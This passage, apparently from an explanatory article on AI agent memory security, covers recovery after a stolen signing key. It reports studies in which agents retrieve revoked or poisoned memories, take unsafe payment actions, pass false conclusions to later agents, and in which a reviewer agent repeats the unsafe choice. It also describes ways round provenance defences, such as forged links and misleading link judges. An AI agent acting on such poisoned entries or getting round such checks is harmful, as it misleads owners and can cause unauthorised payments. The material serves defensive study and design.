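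The researchers ran each of nine models ten times on each of nine scenarios. In one version of the test, they stored the old policy already marked as revoked. In the other, they supplied plain text describing the change, and the system had to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

| System | Old policy stored as revoked | Change described in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it; unsafe action in 44.2% of trials | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
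| mem0, default settings | Withheld it; no unsafe actions | 0 of 9 |
| mem0, filter switched off | Returned it; unsafe action in 42.1% of trials | 0 of 9 |
| langmem and cognee | Deleted it | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Does not allow this kind of entry | 6 of 9, but hid the mark from the application |

Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies matched the questions better because their wording was more absolute. The study's revoked records were genuine but outdated. Someone who steals the signing key can choose the wording of a forged record, so the forgery could rank just as high even after it is quarantined.

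Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered the unsafe rate for these two configurations from 43.1% to only 37.2%, because the prompt didn't identify which policy was outdated. Removing marked records before the model saw them lowered the rate to zero in 1,620 trials. The owner should therefore enforce the quarantine in the software that reads the memory, and test it by asking questions that can be answered only from a quarantined entry.

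### Honest entries built on false ones

Even this filter failed once agents began recording their own conclusions. In a follow-up test on Graphiti, agents that had chosen the unsafe action wrote their decision into the memory, and new agents then received related tasks with the filter on. When the decision was stored as an explicit record, the new agents acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third. The filter blocked the revoked policy but not the decision based on it, because the decision had no mark. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, the rates were between 7.5% and 12.8%, because it stored only 12% of the decisions.

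Adding a reviewing agent that used the same memory did not help either. With the filter off, the reviewer chose the same unsafe action as the first agent 96.3% of the time, without having seen the first agent's proposal.

The purchasing agent can make the same mistake after its key is safe again. Suppose that, before the quarantine takes effect, it writes entry 11, a monthly summary that calls the sham firm a reliable supplier with approved invoices. The signer is honest and the new key is sound, but the summary is based on entries 6 and 7. Quarantining only those two entries leaves the summary in place.

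To find such entries, the system needs a record of what went into each one. In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou have each signed entry list its parents, the earlier entries that were in the model's prompt when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the result. Entries also have a risk level, from 0 for trusted sources to 3 for arbitrary outside content. A new entry *c* takes the highest level among its strongly linked parents *p*:

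level(*c*) = max { level(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* },

where *τ* is a threshold the operator sets. Suppose *τ* is 0.3, and entry 11 has two parents: entry 2, with level 0 and weight 0.4, and entry 7, with level 3 and weight 0.6. Entry 11 then gets level 3. The same happens to a plan based on entry 11 if that link is also above 0.3, and so on down the chain. MemLineage refuses sensitive actions, such as payments, that rely on an entry at level 2 or 3, but still lets the agent use the entry to answer harmless questions.

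MemLineage sets the level when it writes the entry, which suits sources already known to be risky. After a theft, the owner has to raise entries 6 to 8 to level 3 and recalculate. The program finds every entry that lists one of them as a parent, then every entry that lists one of those, and so on until it finds no more.

In the simulated tests, MemLineage stopped all three memory attacks, while signatures alone stopped one. Another test used real models over two sessions, with a summary of a hostile document stored in memory. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 25% of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, though so few trials cannot rule out a true rate as high as 16%. MemLineage took about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry.

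Another test used six banking tasks and an agent set up to trust the output of its tools. The attacks succeeded in all six tasks with signatures alone and in none with MemLineage. But when MemLineage refused the false payment, the agent completed the user's task in only two cases. When MemLineage instead replaced the attacker's account number and amount with those on a trusted bill, the agent completed four.

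### Missing and forged links

MemLineage treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted, so a missing or weak link can hide contamination. A second model could judge the link weights, but its scores may fall as a false claim passes through successive summaries. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose first score was 0.9 and whose later scores were each 70% of the one before. The fifth link's weight is then 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the warning disappears at the fifth summary. The hostile text might also lead the judge to give low scores.

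A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on entries without parents. In the tests, it also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had entered directly.

The safest method for repair after a key theft is MemLineage's simplest, which gives full weight to everything in the prompt. It will flag some entries that the suspect ones did not affect, but the owner only has to check the flagged entries, not delete them. Recording only the sources that a summary cites would miss too much because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* explains, a false memory can cause an action without serving as evidence for it.

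A thief who holds the key can also write false links, a case that Ouyang and Hou exclude. Suppose the owner finds that entry 6 is false and searches only for its descendants. If the thief left entry 6 out of entry 7's list of parents, the search will miss the false approval. The owner should therefore start the search from the whole suspect interval, regardless of the links inside it. Forged links cannot make entries 1 to 5 look contaminated, because contamination passes only from parent to child. They become dangerous if the owner dates the theft too late and accepts one of the thief's entries as sound.

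When links are missing, an investigator can work backwards from the harm. *MemAudit* (2026) starts from an agent's bad behaviour, estimates how much each memory contributed to it, looks for entries that are inconsistent with the rest, and ranks the suspects for removal. This greatly reduced the success of attacks in its tests, but the method can only be used after something has gone wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a repair covers only the descendants that somebody has found, so the owner should keep the list of suspect entries and search again whenever new links are found.

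### Changes to how often a memory appears

A thief can disable a memory without changing its text. Many memory systems give each entry a weight that affects how often a search returns it. If the thief lowers the weight of entry 1, the agent may rarely see the rule that large payments need approval, even though the entry's signature still verifies.

MutMem, Saidi's memory system, keeps a signed record of these changes to a memory's weight. Weights range from 0.1 to 3, so no change can remove a memory completely. Each signature covers the memory's identifier, the old weight, the new weight and a digest of the event that caused the change, and each change links to the one before. In tests, the verifier detected altered records, altered signatures and a weight that did not match its history. Each change took about 5 milliseconds and used just under a kilobyte of storage.

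Someone with the signing key could lower entry 1's weight from 1 to 0.1 in one validly signed step. At the default setting, each of MutMem's own updates changes a weight by at most about 22%, so a drop of 90% would stand out. The owner can find the last weight from before the theft and restore it with a new change, without erasing the thief's change.

MutMem similarly keeps the text of suspected poison and adds a signed label, which later evidence can confirm or refute. The labels kept all 500 hostile passages in the test out of the top five search results and raised the share of correct answers under attack by 25 percentage points. The first passage in each group of five looked harmless when it arrived, and the system labelled it only after the others revealed the pattern. Deleting suspected poison would have destroyed four genuine passages, out of 18,808, that the system labelled by mistake.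 Saidi tuned the detector on the same material, so it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

### Running the honest work again

An entry that descends from a false one may still contain useful work. Entry 11, for example, might correctly summarise a month of genuine deliveries except for one sentence about the sham firm. Researchers who study intrusions into ordinary computers faced the same problem. Kim (2014), in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, notes that cleaning up by hand takes days or weeks and still doesn't guarantee that every trace of the attack is gone.

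*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system that automates this work. While the computer runs normally, Retro records which actions depended on which. After an attack, it undoes the direct effects of the attacker's action, then re-runs the legitimate actions that the attack had influenced.

1. The owner loads entries 1 to 5 and entry 10, the payment that the bank confirmed, into a clean copy of the agent.
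2. The agent writes the monthly summary again from these entries and any sound ones since.
3. The new summary replaces entry 11 in the agent's working memory, though the old one stays in the log.
4. The agent repeats the process for every plan or preference that used entry 11.

The copy must have no access to payments or email, or it might pay real invoices a second time. A language model may also word the summary differently on each run, so a difference between the two versions does not prove that the false entries influenced the first.

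*Ancora* (2025) uses a related method for web applications. It traces every file that a malicious request affected, returns the file system to a clean snapshot, and replays only the writes it has confirmed as legitimate. The method is harder to apply when false information has spread to other machines. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) extends Retro to track dependencies between machines, but only as an early prototype. If the purchasing agent has recommended the sham firm to another company's agent, the purchasing agent's owner can send a correction but cannot re-run the other agent's work.

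### Actions that have already happened

Repairing the log does not recover the $20,000. The owner can only compensate for the payment, which means taking a new action to offset it. *EvoChain* (2024), a recovery system for blockchain applications, distinguishes compensation from rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. Course notes from the University of Washington give cancelled orders after the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and free credit monitoring after a data breach as examples of compensation.

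Compensating actions are often urgent, since a bank is more likely to recover a payment before the recipient moves the money. Before repairing the memory, the owner should therefore list every outside action since the earliest time the compromise could have happened. Records from the bank, the mail server and the suppliers are better for this than the agent's log, because a thief may have left actions out of the log. The agent should then record each compensating action as a new entry, so that it does not later mistake a refund for income or request the same refund twice.

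### When forgetting is better

Marking doubtful entries and keeping them preserves evidence and lets the owner correct mistakes. It is the wrong choice if the memory system does not enforce the mark, and several systems that Shen and colleagues tested did not. It is also risky when the entry is an instruction aimed at the model, because reading it is enough for the attack to work. A doubtful entry that the agent could easily replace, such as a supplier's opening hours, is hardly worth keeping.

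Removing a memory from an agent requires removing its copies too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a memory can survive in linked records after ordinary searches stop returning it, so a failed search does not prove that the agent has forgotten it. Selective forgetting may also damage sound knowledge. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a method modelled on how people lose intrusive memories, but acknowledges that poisoned memories are often deeply entangled with useful ones.

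The owner can usually preserve a doubtful entry and still keep it away from the agent by moving it to an archive that the agent cannot search. If even the archive should not hold the text, for instance because the thief planted someone's medical records, the log must remain verifiable after the text is deleted. In a chain that hashes each entry's contents directly, a verifier cannot recompute the links once the text is gone. If the signer first hashes the contents and puts only that digest in the chain, the owner can delete the text, keep the 32-byte digest, and still verify every other entry.
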